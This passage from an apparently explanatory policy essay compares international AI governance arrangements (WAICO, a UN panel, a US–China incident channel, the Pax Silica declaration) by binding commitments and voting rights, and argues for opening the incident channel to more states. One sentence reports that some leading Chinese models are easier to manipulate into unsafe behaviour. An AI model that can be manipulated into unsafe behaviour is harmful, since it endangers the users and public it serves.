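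This criticism is plausible, given who founded WAICO, but the organisation has done too little so far to show whether it is right. Caster himself describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective for now. Blablová thinks WAICO may mainly bring together activities China already carries out with individual countries. She expects it to give Beijing a reliable group of supporters at the UN, and expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models than through official documents. She also thinks WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing, since some leading Chinese models are easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

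Chatham House notes that China's call for "human control" of AI effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The United States and China can therefore agree that humans should control AI while disagreeing about which humans should and what they may use it for.

### Equality for two and equality for everyone

The American and Chinese arrangements offer different kinds of equality. The table sets out what each one commits its members to.

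| Arrangement | Binding commitment | Same terms for all participants? | Who votes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | None on AI development | Yes | The General Assembly appoints the panel, with one vote per state |
| US–China dialogue and channel | None so far | In principle | Nobody, and either side can refuse |
| Shenzhen understanding | No published agreement | Yes, as Bessent described it | Nobody |
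| Pax Silica declaration | Political promises to cooperate | All ten signed the same text | Nobody |
| WAICO | Membership duties, such as contributions | Equal votes, unequal contributions | Every member equally |

The talks between Washington and Beijing treat the two as equals. Each can veto anything it dislikes, and neither has to accept a duty that the other refuses. This equality matters to China, which would reject terms that marked it as inferior, but it does nothing for the status of other states. Japan and Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration but are still not part of the incident channel, although an accident in the United States, their largest ally, could easily affect them. Brazil and Kenya have equal votes in WAICO, but those votes give them no say over American laboratories and, at present, little over Chinese ones.

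The two governments could narrow this gap without giving up much. If they agreed on which incidents to report and opened the channel to other states under the same duty to report, the channel would become a multilateral regime in Ruggie's sense. The United States would keep its lead and could not be outvoted, because members would only exchange warnings. The main drawback for the United States would be that more governments, including some it doesn't trust, would learn when an American system had failed.
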